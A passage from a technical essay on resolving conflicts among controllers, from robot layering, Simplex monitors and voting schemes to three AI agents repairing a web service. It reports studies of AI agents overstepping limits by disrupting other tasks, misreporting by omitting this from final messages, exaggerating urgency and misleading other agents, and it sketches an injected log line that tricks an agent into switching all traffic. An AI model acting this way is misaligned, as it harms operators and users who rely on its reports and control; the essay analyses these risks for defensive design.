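In the doorway task, six agents must pass through a bottleneck and reach their goals within 24 ticks. In the hub task, four agents each visit a shared central square and return home. Chen and colleagues ran each rule on 24 random variations of each task. In a separate test of 120 random situations, they counted how many moves each rule allowed in a single tick. An exhaustive search found 495 possible moves in total.

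| Rule | Doorway: agents at their goal | Doorway: agents with 8 or more failed moves in a row | Doorway: runs in which all six finished | Hub: agents finished | Single-tick moves allowed (of 495) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | 31.25% | 68.75% | 0% | 0% | 465 |
| Sequential | 89.58% | 4.17% | 50% | 100% | 451 |
| Fixed rank | 91.67% | 7.64% | 62.5% | 100% | 487 |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% | 62.5% | 100% | 488 |
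| Rotation | 88.89% | 8.33% | 50% | 100% | 487 |

Joint rejection did far worse than the rest. At the doorway, random tickets beat it by 59 percentage points (95% interval 50 to 68). The likely reason is that agents whose requests fail stay where they are, observe the same situation at the next tick and request the same square again. In the hub task, where every agent tries to enter the central square, none ever completed the trip under joint rejection. An arbiter that refused all three repairs whenever the web service's agents disagreed would get stuck in the same way.

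The differences among the other four rules are too small to matter. In 24 runs of six agents, 132 of the 144 agents reached their goals under fixed rank, 130 under random tickets, 129 under sequential commitment and 128 under rotation. Long waits were also similar, affecting 11 agents under fixed rank and 12 under rotation. Fixed rank caused no more long waits than rotation because an agent that reaches its goal stays there and stops competing. A fixed ranking makes an agent wait indefinitely only if higher-ranked agents keep making new requests, which they don't do in the doorway task.

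Sequential commitment has a different drawback, which is that its results can depend on the order in which requests arrive. Chen and colleagues fed the same six requests to each rule in all 720 possible orders, for eight kinds of situation. The other four rules gave the same positions every time, as long as the ranks stayed the same. Sequential commitment gave four different results when agents competed for squares and six when they moved in a line, each into the square ahead. In effect, it ranks agents by how early they answer. Among AI agents, that would favour a small, fast model over a slower one that had reasoned about the problem.

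No rule that used ranks found the best set of moves every time. Fixed rank and random tickets each missed it in six of the 120 situations, because the arbiter picks a winner for each square without checking whether that winner can move there. If another agent then blocks the winner, the arbiter doesn't reassign the square to a loser.

The agents in all these trials were scripts that followed the shortest path, not language models. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 archived runs with language-model agents. These contained 5,379 usable proposals and 150 moves, but no two valid moves had the same destination, so replaying the runs under all five rules gave identical positions. In one live trial with language models, two agents competed for a square in the same tick, but a server error ended the trial soon afterwards. The study gives good reason to avoid joint rejection, but it doesn't show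 how an AI agent behaves after it loses. A script repeats its request, whereas an AI agent might take another route, complain to the winner or look for a way around the arbiter.

### Priority inversion and the Mars Pathfinder

The highest-ranked controller may need a lock that a low-ranked controller holds. If controllers ranked between them keep the low-ranked one from running, the highest-ranked controller has to wait for all of them. Engineers call this priority inversion, and the best-known case occurred on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander.

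The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997. *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Mike Jones, 1997) recounts that its computer began to reset itself a few days into the mission. Many tasks shared the computer's one processor, which ran the highest-ranked task that was ready. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), written by the leader of the software team, explains that the fault involved three tasks. A low-ranked task collected weather data. A distribution task, third in the ranking, passed new data from the instruments to the other tasks. A scheduling task with a still higher rank prepared the next exchange of data eight times a second, and checked each time that the distribution task had finished.

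The resets came about as follows:

1. The weather task took a lock on a list inside the operating system. Before it could release the lock, several medium-ranked tasks became ready and took over the processor.
2. The distribution task woke up with new weather data to deliver. It needed the same lock, so it had to wait.
3. The medium-ranked tasks went on running, since they outranked the weather task, which therefore couldn't release the lock.
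4. The scheduling task woke up, found that the distribution task had missed its deadline, and reset the computer.

Reeves reports that the data already collected survived each reset, but the spacecraft postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day. This corrects Jones, who wrote that each reset lost data.

Priority inheritance solves this problem. While a high-ranked task waits for a lock, the task that holds the lock takes on the same high rank. The weather task would have outranked the medium-ranked tasks until it released the lock. Jones and Reeves (1997) credit the method to Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky, who had published it in 1990. The operating system already supported it, but its developers had left it off for this type of lock to save time.

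*Priority Inversion*, a later article by Reeves, describes how the team reproduced the fault on the ground in under 18 hours and then found that the setting applied to every lock of that type. The engineers therefore had to check that turning it on would do no harm elsewhere before they sent the change to Mars. They had seen a reset before the landing but could not make it happen again. The fault appeared only when the medium-ranked tasks were busy, and the tests had assumed lower data rates than the spacecraft achieved.

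AI agents can have the same problem when they share limited computing time and their rank determines who gets it. Suppose the security agent, ranked third, holds the deployment lock and needs five more minutes of computing time to finish. The release agent, ranked second, starts a 30-minute series of tests. The availability agent, ranked first, needs the lock, so it waits 35 minutes for the tests and then the security agent to finish. With priority inheritance, the security agent would run before the tests, and the wait would fall to five minutes. But inheritance doesn't reduce the computing time the security agent needs, and it doesn't help when two agents each hold a lock the other needs.

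### When the top-ranked controller is wrong

A fixed ranking works well when controllers sometimes fail to respond. If each of the three repair agents fails to respond 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are silent together only one time in a million. But the top-ranked controller is a single point of failure when its commands are wrong. If the top-ranked agent orders a harmful repair 5% of the time, the arbiter carries out a harmful repair 5% of the time, however good the other two agents are, because it consults them only when the top-ranked agent has nothing valid to propose.

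On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped abruptly. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the drop to the flight control computers. These normally follow the pilot's sidestick, but two automatic mechanisms can push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. They are there mainly to prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift. While the mechanisms were active on this flight, the sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch, so their commands took priority over the pilot's.

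Three units supplied the angle of attack. About two minutes before the drop, unit 1 began to send brief false values that it marked as valid. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three units to catch errors. When a false value appeared, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings without comparing them. This method failed if another false value was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, as happened on Flight 72. Unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, for an average of about 26. One mechanism commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, the other commanded 6, and the computers added the two commands.

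The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the input had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft was well protected against a computer that stopped responding, because a backup could take over. The computers would also have rejected unit 1 for the rest of the flight if its reading had stayed wrong for more than a second. Another computer took over after the first drop, but it applied the same method to the same false data, so the nose dropped again less than three minutes later. This time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The computers then changed to a backup mode in which one of the two mechanisms no longer operated.

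The captain, meanwhile, had noticed that his display was unreliable and was flying by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. He had a better process model than the computers, but their commands took priority over his.

The accident does not justify always giving the pilot priority. The ATSB found no other case of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and automatic protection against stalls is valuable. The investigators also thought a worse outcome very unlikely, partly because the mechanisms had limited authority. The mechanisms could order little more than the 10 degrees they ordered in this case, and they were restricted or switched off near the ground. After the accident, Airbus redesigned the method, and the ATSB reports that false data from any one unit no longer affects it.

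### An AI agent in first place

The Airbus designers knew which measurements their computers would use and could try to list the ways each might go wrong, though they missed one. An AI agent works from logs, error messages and messages from other agents, and anyone who can add text to these can try to mislead it. An attacker could add a line to the error log that reports a break-in at the main site and calls for an immediate switch. If the availability agent treats the line as true and orders the switch, the arbiter will move all the traffic, because the command is valid and comes from the top-ranked agent. The attacker doesn't need a password for the router. The false line also remains in the log when the agent checks again, unlike the false reading on Flight 72, which lasted less than a second.

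The lower-ranked agents might not object, either. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) presented one participant as an authority and found that other agents then dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of the authority's position.

Many schemes let a controller mark a request as urgent to move it up the ranking, which gives an AI agent a reason to exaggerate. An agent that marks everything as urgent puts itself in first place, but if every agent does this, the original ranking applies again. Some evidence suggests that language models take such opportunities. In *Emergent Risks*, agents competed for a small amount of cheap computing time, and some repeatedly paid a fee for guaranteed priority, which left others with slower service or unfinished jobs. Huang and colleagues also report that warnings to behave fairly were often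 not enough.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines procedures that pair participants by their stated preferences. Agents that misreported their preferences did get better partners under a procedure that rewards misreporting, but under a more complicated one, misreporting often backfired. The analysis was exploratory and the agents could see everyone's preferences, but a rule that favors commands labeled "urgent" is very easy to exploit.

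The evidence that need makes agents less truthful is weaker. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending misleading messages. With a different set of AI judges, the odds ratio fell to 1.10, which is compatible with no effect. Even the higher ratio might reflect carelessness rather than an attempt to obtain goods.

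The operators can avoid the problem by having the arbiter measure urgency itself, for example from the share of customer requests that fail. They also need to enforce the ranking in software. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASHBENCH*, gave AI agents tasks that required a resource another task was already using, along with enough system privileges to interfere with that task. In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and the existing one failed. An instruction not to affect existing tasks made this less common but didn't stop it, and explicit permission to stop local processes made it more common. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how it had handled it. Telling the availability agent that it ranks first might, like that permission, make it more likely to interfere with other tasks, so it may be better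 to keep the ranking in the arbiter and out of the agent's instructions.

A top-ranked AI agent also needs limits like those on the Airbus mechanisms. The arbiter could allow it one switch per hour, for instance, and never let it take both sites out of service. Such limits reduce the damage from a wrong command, but they would also block a second switch within the hour even if the service needed it.

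Another approach is to rank objectives instead of agents. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes an arbiter for AI agents that adjust a mobile phone network. The arbiter admits a change only if it improves the most important unmet objective without harming a more important one that is already met. For the web service, the first objective might be that customers get answers, and the second that no suspect code runs. The arbiter would admit the switch because it restores service. It could then admit a rollback at the main site, where there are no longer any customers to disturb, and would afterwards reject any attempt to reinstall the suspect version.

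The arbiter also enforces a minimum time between changes to the same setting, longer than the monitoring system takes to show the effect of a change. If the effect takes five minutes to appear, a six-minute gap ensures that the next command is based on data that includes it. *Taming the Agentic RAN* only sketches the proof that this stabilises the agents' behaviour. The method also depends on the arbiter recognising which objectives a command will help or harm. That is feasible for a few network settings, but harder for a rollback whose effects nobody knows until it has run.

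## Subsumption and layered control

A layered system resolves conflicts through the connections between its controllers, rather than sending every command through one arbiter as a fixed ranking does. The best-known layered design is the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks developed for mobile robots at MIT in the 1980s.

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control program into layers by task. Each layer links the sensors to the motors for one task, such as avoiding objects, and all the layers run at the same time. The designer builds and debugs the lowest layer first, then leaves it unchanged and adds the next one on top. Most robot programs at the time worked as a chain, in which one part processed the sensor data, the next built a model of the surroundings, another made a plan and the last carried it out. Those robots could not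 run until every part existed.

Each layer consists of small programs, or modules, that send one another messages along fixed connections called wires. The modules share no memory, nobody acknowledges a message, and a new message overwrites one that the receiver has not yet read. An upper layer intervenes by attaching its own wire to a module in a lower layer, in one of two ways:

- **Suppression** acts on a module's input. The upper layer's message replaces the usual one, and for a set time no messages from the usual source get through.
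- **Inhibition** acts on a module's output. It blocks the module's messages for a set time and puts nothing in their place.

If a lower layer keeps commanding a left turn, an upper layer can suppress that command and replace it with a right turn, so the robot turns right. If the upper layer inhibits the command instead, the robot receives no turning command.

### Allen's three layers

Brooks's first robot of this type, Allen, was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonars. It had three layers:

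- **Avoid.** Every object that the sonars detect counts as a force pushing the robot away, and the force falls with the square of the distance. The layer adds up the forces and, if the total is large enough, commands a move in that direction. A separate reflex halts the robot when something is directly ahead.
- **Wander.** About every ten seconds, this layer generates a new random heading.
- **Explore.** This layer looks for distant open space and sends headings towards it.

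With only the first layer running, Allen sat in an open space until somebody approached, then moved away. Two people could herd it through a doorway.

The wander layer adds its random heading to the forces from the avoid layer, which is command fusion inside a scheme that otherwise selects one command. Suppose the heading is north with a strength of 1, and an object 2 metres to the east pushes the robot west with a strength of 1/2² = 1/4. The sum points about 14 degrees west of north. If the object is 1 metre away, the push is as strong as the heading, and the robot goes north-west.

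In Brooks's design, a later, higher layer can override an earlier one, even when the earlier one is collision avoidance, the most basic layer. The wander layer's combined heading suppresses the avoid layer's own command. Allen still keeps clear of objects because the wander layer has already included the avoid layer's forces in its sum and because, according to Brooks (1990) in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the halt reflex went on working unchanged. Both were the designer's choices. If he had wired the random heading straight to the motors, it would have replaced the avoid layer's command, leaving only the halt reflex to prevent a collision.

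The explore layer's headings suppress the random ones and go into the same sum. Allen therefore strays from the explore layer's path whenever it passes an object, so the explore layer has to measure how far the robot has actually moved and send corrections.

The layers can also bring each other to a standstill. If a false sonar reading makes the explore layer choose a goal behind a wall, the robot approaches until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall almost cancel out. The program ignores very small forces, so the robot stops. The effect is like a deadlock, although neither layer is waiting for the other and both are working as designed. Brooks had included a module that starts a new search for open space whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds, and this got Allen moving again. A timer that reacts to lack of progress is useful because it works without identifying why the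 controllers are stuck.

The evidence that Allen avoided collisions is modest. Brooks's 1986 article reports no collisions over several hours, but the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

### What survives a failure

*A Mobile Robot Project* (Brooks, 1985) argues for layers with a borrowed comparison. It likens the usual robot program to a diamond, which a single flaw ruins, and an animal's brain to a ball of mud, which is still a ball of mud after losing a lump. The robot existed, but Brooks had not yet implemented the algorithms, so this was an argument for the design rather than a finding.

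The argument holds when an upper layer fails, because the layer stops sending messages, its suppression lapses, and the lower layer's commands take effect again. The suppression time determines how soon this happens. In the original version, one message could suppress a lower layer for a long period. By 1990, suppression lasted for two ticks of a clock, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, and an upper layer had to keep sending messages, up to 25 a second, to stay in control. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 4 centimetres in 0.08 seconds. With a suppression time of 20 seconds, the lower layer could stay suppressed for that long after the upper layer had failed.

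A layer that is stuck but still signalling is more dangerous than one that goes silent. If it sends the same wrong heading at every tick, it keeps renewing its suppression of the lower layers, because the wire passes on messages regardless of their content. In Allen, the halt reflex would limit the damage but could not give control back to the lower layers.

Faults in a lower layer spread to the layers above it. The wander layer gets its information about obstacles from the avoid layer, and it acts only when it has received both a force and a heading. If the force messages stop, the robot stays where it is, which is harmless. If the sonars miss an obstacle, the messages keep arriving with the wrong force, and the robot drives towards the obstacle. Gat (1998) points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that surfaces can reflect sonar as a mirror reflects light, so an obstacle doesn't show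 up in the readings. On the real robot, all three layers relied on sonar because the camera module for the explore layer was unfinished. One smooth wall could therefore cause errors in all of them, which would be a common-cause failure.

The web service could have layers too. The bottom layer might be a short script that moves customers to the standby site when the main site fails its health checks. The release agent sits above it and suppresses the script while restarting the service. If the agent crashes, the suppression lapses and the script moves the customers. But an AI agent may think for three minutes between actions, so the suppression has to last longer than that, and after a crash customers could wait that long to be moved. A small helper program that renewed the suppression every second would allow a shorter time limit, but it might keep renewing after the agent had got stuck.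 Renewing only when the agent completes a step of the repair is safer, although a healthy agent may then lose control during a slow step.

### Criticisms and replies

Roboticists soon found that priorities are hard to see in a subsumption system. An engineer has to trace every suppressing and inhibiting wire to find out which command will win, whereas a fixed ranking can be read from a list. According to *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture*, priorities are difficult to specify when independent modules have no hierarchy or sequence to control them, but a central controller that decides where to direct attention may fail to notice dangers.

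The wiring is also hard to change. In *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, Scheutz and Andronache class subsumption among the schemes that select the winner by their structure and cannot adapt while running. They propose letting a robot switch between selection schemes, for example blending commands in normal operation but letting an alarm interrupt everything in an emergency. Switching improved performance in their experiments with simulated and physical robots, though they had chosen in advance seven kinds of situation in which they expected it to help.

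Arkin and MacKenzie, in *Planning to Behave*, object that subsumption makes poor use of knowledge about the world and doesn't adjust well when users' goals change. They propose a hybrid in which a planner uses maps and the user's goals to choose and configure a set of behaviours, which then control the robot without consulting the maps. If the robot can't reach its goal, the planner makes a new plan. In the web service, operators could tell the planner that a leak of customer data matters more today than an outage, and it would reorder the repairs.

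Another criticism is that the layers depend on each other's internal workings. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley and Pipitone, who had tried the architecture. They found that upper layers interfere with the internal functions of lower ones, so designers can't develop them separately, and a small change to a low layer or to the vehicle can force a redesign of the whole controller. They added that the choice of which of two behaviours counts as higher can be arbitrary, and that sometimes the lower one should take priority.

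Brooks made two replies. In the 1990 version of his system, he grouped modules into behaviours and did not let one behaviour reach inside another. He also wanted behaviours to communicate less by wire and more "through the world", by observing each other's effects. Hartley and Pipitone rarely found this useful, because very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. The web service has the same problem. A server that isn't answering may have crashed, or the release agent may be restarting it, and an agent that only watches the server can't tell which.

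Barriers between behaviours do not determine how the behaviours will interact. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks acknowledges that critics had found the theory behind robots built from such behaviours inadequate. The main open concerns he lists include how independent behaviours can be and how much they must rely on and interfere with one another.

Herbert, the most ambitious of the subsumption robots, was supposed to find and collect soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task without a fault. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. Their upper layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of suppressing their results. Gat's comparison is suggestive at best, because Herbert had the much harder job of finding cans with a vision system, as Gat concedes, and because Gat had developed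 a rival architecture.

When one command replaces another, information is lost. *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control* (Rosenblatt and Payton, 1989) argues that subsumption is limited because other parts of the system can't access the information inside a behaviour. Suppose an upper layer scores a left turn at 0.9 and a right turn at 0.8, while a lower layer, which has detected a hole on the left, scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. The right turn has the higher total, 1.7 against 1.0. But the upper layer sends only its highest-scoring option, the left turn, and suppresses the lower layer's command. Letting the layers vote on every option would preserve the scores.

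Allen's wander layer uses another solution. It takes the avoid layer's forces as input before suppressing that layer's command. This works, but it makes the upper layer depend on the lower layer's calculations, a dependence that Hartley and Pipitone criticized.

### Letting the simple controller override

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, reverses Brooks's arrangement. A complex controller, which may be a trained neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the system. A simple controller that engineers have verified sits beneath it. A monitor gives control to the simple controller when it predicts that the complex one could push the system past a safety limit. Runtime assurance is the broader term for checking a system in this way while it operates.

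The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system within its limits. Engineers first work out the states from which it can do so, called recoverable states. At each check, the monitor tests whether every state the system could reach under the complex controller before the next check is recoverable. If so, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

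Take a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, driving towards a wall. Its simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared, and the monitor checks twice a second. Before the next check the robot can travel 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre, and braking from top speed takes another 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. The monitor therefore has to intervene if the wall is less than 3 metres away. In general, with distance *d*, top speed *v*, time between checks *T* and braking *a*, the condition for switching is

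*d* < *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If the wall is 3.2 metres away at one check, the complex controller keeps control. At the next check the distance is 2.2 metres, so the simple controller takes over and the robot stops 0.2 metres from the wall. A monitor that switched controllers only when the wall was 1 metre away would act too late to prevent a collision.

The robot will now stop however the complex controller fails, even if it is stuck on a harmful command, a failure that subsumption handles badly. But this protection can be lost if any one of the monitor, switch, simple controller or sensors fails, or if the numbers in the condition are wrong. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so the 3-metre rule will let it hit the wall. Flight 72 showed the risk of this arrangement when its automatic protection acted on wrong sensor data and overrode a pilot who was right.

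### Rapid switching

Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the complex controller. If it does so as soon as the condition for taking over no longer holds, control may switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering.

Suppose an AI agent decides how many servers the web service uses and tries to keep costs down. The simple controller turns on every server. The queue of waiting requests must not exceed 1,000. The monitor checks the queue once a second and switches to the simple controller at 800 to leave some room. The queue grows by 10 requests a second under the agent and shrinks by 10 a second under the simple controller.

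When the queue reaches 800, the simple controller takes over. A second later the queue is down to 790, so the agent gets control back, and a second after that the queue is at 800 again. The two controllers are in a livelock, even though each is working as designed. Control switches 3,600 times an hour, and the servers never finish starting up or shutting down.

A margin separates the two thresholds. If the agent gets control back only when the queue falls to 500, the queue takes 30 seconds to fall and 30 seconds to rise again. The margin must also be wider than the noise in the measurements. If the count can be off by 20 in either direction, a margin of 10 would not stop the chattering.

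A minimum dwell time keeps the simple controller in charge for a fixed period, regardless of the queue's length. With a dwell time of five minutes and no margin, the queue empties in 80 seconds and stays empty for the remaining 220. The agent then gets control back, and the queue takes 80 seconds to reach 800 again. One cycle lasts 380 seconds and contains two switches.

| Rule for returning control | Switches per hour | Share of time under the agent |
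|---|---|---|
| Queue below 800 | 3,600 | 50% |
| Queue down to 500 | 120 | 50% |
| Queue below 800, after at least 5 minutes | 19 | 21% |

The dwell time causes the fewest switches but loses most of the savings the agent was meant to make. It must apply only to the simple controller, because if the agent were also guaranteed five minutes, the queue would grow by 3,000 requests in that time, three times the limit.

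Neither remedy stops the agent from using too few servers, which is what causes the switching. After, say, three switches in an hour, the monitor could leave the simple controller in charge and report the problem to the operators.

### Fixed checks beneath AI agents

Work on AI agents gives a reason to put the limits in separate software. In 2026, Xie and colleagues found that instructing agents not to affect other tasks did not reliably stop them from doing so. A check outside the model applies whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

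*Taming the Agentic RAN* describes an arbiter for mobile phone networks that acts as a check of this kind by refusing harmful changes. The arbiter also enforces a dwell time, which is a minimum time between changes to one setting. Unlike Simplex, it has no simple controller that takes over after a refusal. The old setting stays in force, which is good enough if it was safe.

For the web service, the operators could add a simple controller: a script that moves all customers to whichever site is healthy. The monitor would then allow a command only if it leaves a healthy site for the script to use. If the availability agent requests to take the main site offline while the standby is running, the monitor allows it. If the security agent then requests to take the standby offline, the monitor blocks it. The operators don't have to list that combination of commands beforehand, because the monitor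 checks the resulting state. The monitor must process commands one at a time and update its record after each. If it checked both requests against the same snapshot, it would approve both and leave customers with no site.

The comparison with robots has several limits. A robot receives a stream of small commands, and a bad one moves it a few centimetres before the next arrives. An AI agent may issue one command in three minutes, and that command may delete a database. A monitor that watches for a gradual approach to a limit would not detect the danger in time, so the monitor has to check the command's whole effect before it runs.

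The effect of a command typed into a server's command line is also harder to judge. Simple physics predicts where a heading and a speed will lead, but a typed command could do almost anything. If the check blocks a list of forbidden commands, an agent can write one of them into a file and run the file, perhaps without intending to evade the check. The remedy is again to limit the agent to named operations, in this case ones with known effects.

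There may also be no safe state to return to. Allen could safely stand still, but a failing web service keeps failing if nothing is done. Halfway through a rollback, neither continuing nor stopping may be safe. The operators can reduce this risk by dividing the work so that each step leaves a safe state to return to, for instance by moving customers to the standby site before the rollback starts. If the standby site is already down, no such state exists, and a monitor that requires one would block every repair that takes the main site offline, including the one that would end the failure.

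Finally, a monitor may stop a dangerous repair but still leave several safe ones. If the standby site is healthy, the switch, the restart and the rollback could all pass the check, and something else has to choose among them. Giving each agent its own monitor and simple controller could also create a new conflict. The availability agent's simple controller might move all customers to the standby site at the first sign of trouble, while the security agent's simple controller shuts that site down.

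## Voting among controllers

If several repairs would be safe, the operators can let the agents vote on them. A vote uses every agent's opinion, whereas under a fixed ranking only the winning agent's counts. Voting is a way to find an action that suits most controllers when their aims differ, and to let the majority correct the minority when they share an aim but make mistakes. The three repair agents need voting for both purposes, since they weigh speed and security differently and any of them can misread a log.

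### Scoring every option

The Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN) steers robot vehicles by voting. Julio Rosenblatt developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, building on the proposal he and Payton had made in 1989 to let every part of a control program score every option. In DAMN, each behaviour looks after one concern, such as avoiding obstacles, following a road or reaching a goal. The arbiter chooses a turn as follows:

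1. Each behaviour gives every possible turn a vote between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly in favour).
2. The arbiter multiplies each vote by the behaviour's weight and adds up the results for each turn. The user sets the weights, and the arbiter scales them to sum to 1.
3. The arbiter smooths the totals and fits a curve through the best turn and its two neighbours, so that the vehicle can steer between two listed turns.
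4. It sends the turn at the top of the curve to the vehicle, collects the latest votes and starts again.

Suppose obstacle avoidance has a weight of 0.75 and goal seeking has 0.25, and they vote on five turns:

| Turn | Obstacle avoidance | Goal seeking | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| Soft left | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.725 |
| Straight ahead | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.400 |
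| Soft right | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| Hard right | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.100 |

The vehicle turns softly left. Going straight would serve goal seeking best, but soft left is acceptable for it and much better for avoiding the obstacles. The exact weights matter little here, because soft left wins whenever obstacle avoidance has a weight above about 0.45. Rosenblatt ran these two behaviours with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and again with 0.9 and 0.1, and both times the vehicle reached its goals and avoided obstacles. Both settings strongly favour obstacle avoidance, so the test isn't demanding.

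Averaging two commands can steer a vehicle into a tree. Adding up votes avoids this, because obstacle avoidance votes strongly against going straight.

However, a weighted sum gives no behaviour a veto. Suppose there is a rock on the road ahead, and obstacle avoidance has a weight of 0.4 while three other behaviours have 0.2 each. Obstacle avoidance votes −1 for going straight and +1 for swerving, and the other three vote the opposite way. Going straight scores 3 × 0.2 − 0.4 = +0.2, swerving scores −0.2, and the vehicle hits the rock. Obstacle avoidance is guaranteed to win such a vote only if its weight is above one half. It then overrides the others when its votes strongly favour one option, like the top-ranked controller in a fixed ranking, but lets the others decide when they don't.

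DAMN's rule for choosing speed amounts to a veto. Each behaviour sends the arbiter the highest speed that meets its own constraints, and the arbiter picks the lowest. If the behaviours send 12, 8 and 5 metres per second, the vehicle drives at 5. When a person steers the vehicle remotely, DAMN converts the command into votes centred on the turn the operator wants, so obstacle avoidance can still outvote the operator.

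Behaviours can vote at different rates. A reflex might vote ten times a second, and a planner with a large map once every ten seconds. Because the arbiter uses the latest vote from each, the planner's vote may be ten seconds old, and a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time. A behaviour that crashes could also keep influencing the vehicle through its last vote, unless the designer makes old votes expire. If the voters were AI agents that take minutes to decide how to repair a service, the arbiter would have to discard votes cast before the most recent repair.

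### Corybantic and Athens

DAMN works because one designer decides what a vote of +0.8 means for every behaviour. Controllers from different developers have no common scale. Researchers encountered this problem in software-defined computer networks, where a central program configures all the switches and operators can add modules that each pursue one goal. The modules compete for the same machines and links.

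Suppose a customer wants five virtual machines, each with 100 megabits per second of bandwidth to the others. A fault-tolerance module would spread them over several racks, so that the failure of one rack disables at most two of them. A bandwidth module would put all five in one rack to keep their traffic off the links between racks. If a rack holds two of the machines, the network has to reserve min(2, 3) × 100 = 200 megabits per second on the link to that rack. If it holds all five, the network doesn't have to reserve any bandwidth on that link, but a failure of the rack would disable them all.

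In 2013, the answer of AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Corybantic*, was a coordinator that compares such proposals in a common currency. Wang, in *Corybantic and Athens*, a lecture at Temple University, describes its repeating rounds:

1. Some modules propose small changes to the network, such as turning off a switch or moving a virtual machine.
2. Every module puts a value on every proposal, for example in dollars. The value includes the cost of making the change and can be negative.
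3. The coordinator adds up the values and picks the proposal with the highest total, provided it is positive.
4. The affected modules carry out the change.

Suppose the power module calculates that turning off a switch would save $5 a day in electricity, and the service-quality module calculates that it would cost $20 a day in lost revenue. The total is −$15, so the coordinator leaves the switch on. Neither module needs information about how the other calculated its figure.

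Many goals have no obvious price. Suppose the availability and release agents together value restarting the failing web service at $700 more than rolling it back. The restart wins if the security agent prices the danger of running suspect code at $500, but the rollback wins if it prices that danger at $5,000. No market or accounting record supplies this price, so whoever sets it decides the outcome.

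*Democratic Resolution of Resource Conflicts Between SDN Control Programs* (AuYoung, Ma and colleagues, 2014) presents Athens, which replaces the currency with voting. A module can *propose* a state of the network, *compare* two proposals and report which it prefers (or that it has no preference), and *evaluate* a proposal by giving it a score. It needs only two of these three functions. For instance, a module that guards the limited memory in the switches judges other modules' proposals but never makes its own.

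The suitable voting rule depends on the modules' precision and parity. **Precision** is how accurately a module can compare the alternatives. The fault-tolerance module is precise if a proposal with twice the score offers twice the protection against failures. The bandwidth module may be less precise. It prefers a proposal that reserves 15% of the network's core bandwidth to one that reserves 18%, but the difference in value to customers is probably not proportional to those percentages. **Parity** means that the modules' scores are comparable, or that the coordinator can make them comparable.

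A related patent application from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, by AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Network Resource Allocation Proposals*, matches rules to the results of the two tests:

| Precision | Parity | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Add up the scores and take the highest total |
| Yes | No | Give each module the same number of points to divide among the proposals |
| Not in every module | Not needed | Compare the proposals in pairs and take the one with the largest share of votes |

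Corybantic assumes that a module's scores are proportional to the value of each proposal and that scores from different modules are comparable. Both assumptions are probably false for AI agents. A language model can score the three repairs from 0 to 100, but a repair it scores at 80 may not be twice as good as one it scores at 40, and another agent's 80 may not represent the same value. Agents can instead rank the repairs, which requires neither assumption.

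AuYoung, Ma and colleagues report that Athens allocated resources better than either fixed priorities or a round-robin in which modules take turns with equal weight. This result is plausible because both alternatives let one module decide at a time, while a vote can find a proposal that no module ranks first but all find acceptable. But the designers of Athens ran the comparison themselves. Any overall measure of "better" also has to weigh fault tolerance against bandwidth, and modules without parity cannot make that judgement.

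Heorhiadi (2018) criticises such designs because developers have to rewrite their applications to take part in the vote, and the result still does not make the best use of the network. One reason is that the coordinator can only choose among the proposals it receives. For example, a vote cannot produce the compromise of spreading the five machines over two racks unless a module proposes it.

### A tie and a cycle

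The three repair agents can't settle their conflict with a simple vote. Each casts its vote for its own first choice, and the result is one vote each for switch, restart and roll back. Pairwise votes, which use the whole ranking, seem more promising:

- **Switch against restart.** The availability and security agents prefer the switch, so it wins by two to one.
- **Restart against roll back.** The availability and release agents prefer the restart, so it wins by two to one.
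- **Roll back against switch.** The release and security agents prefer the rollback, so it wins by two to one.

Every repair therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking even though each agent has one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

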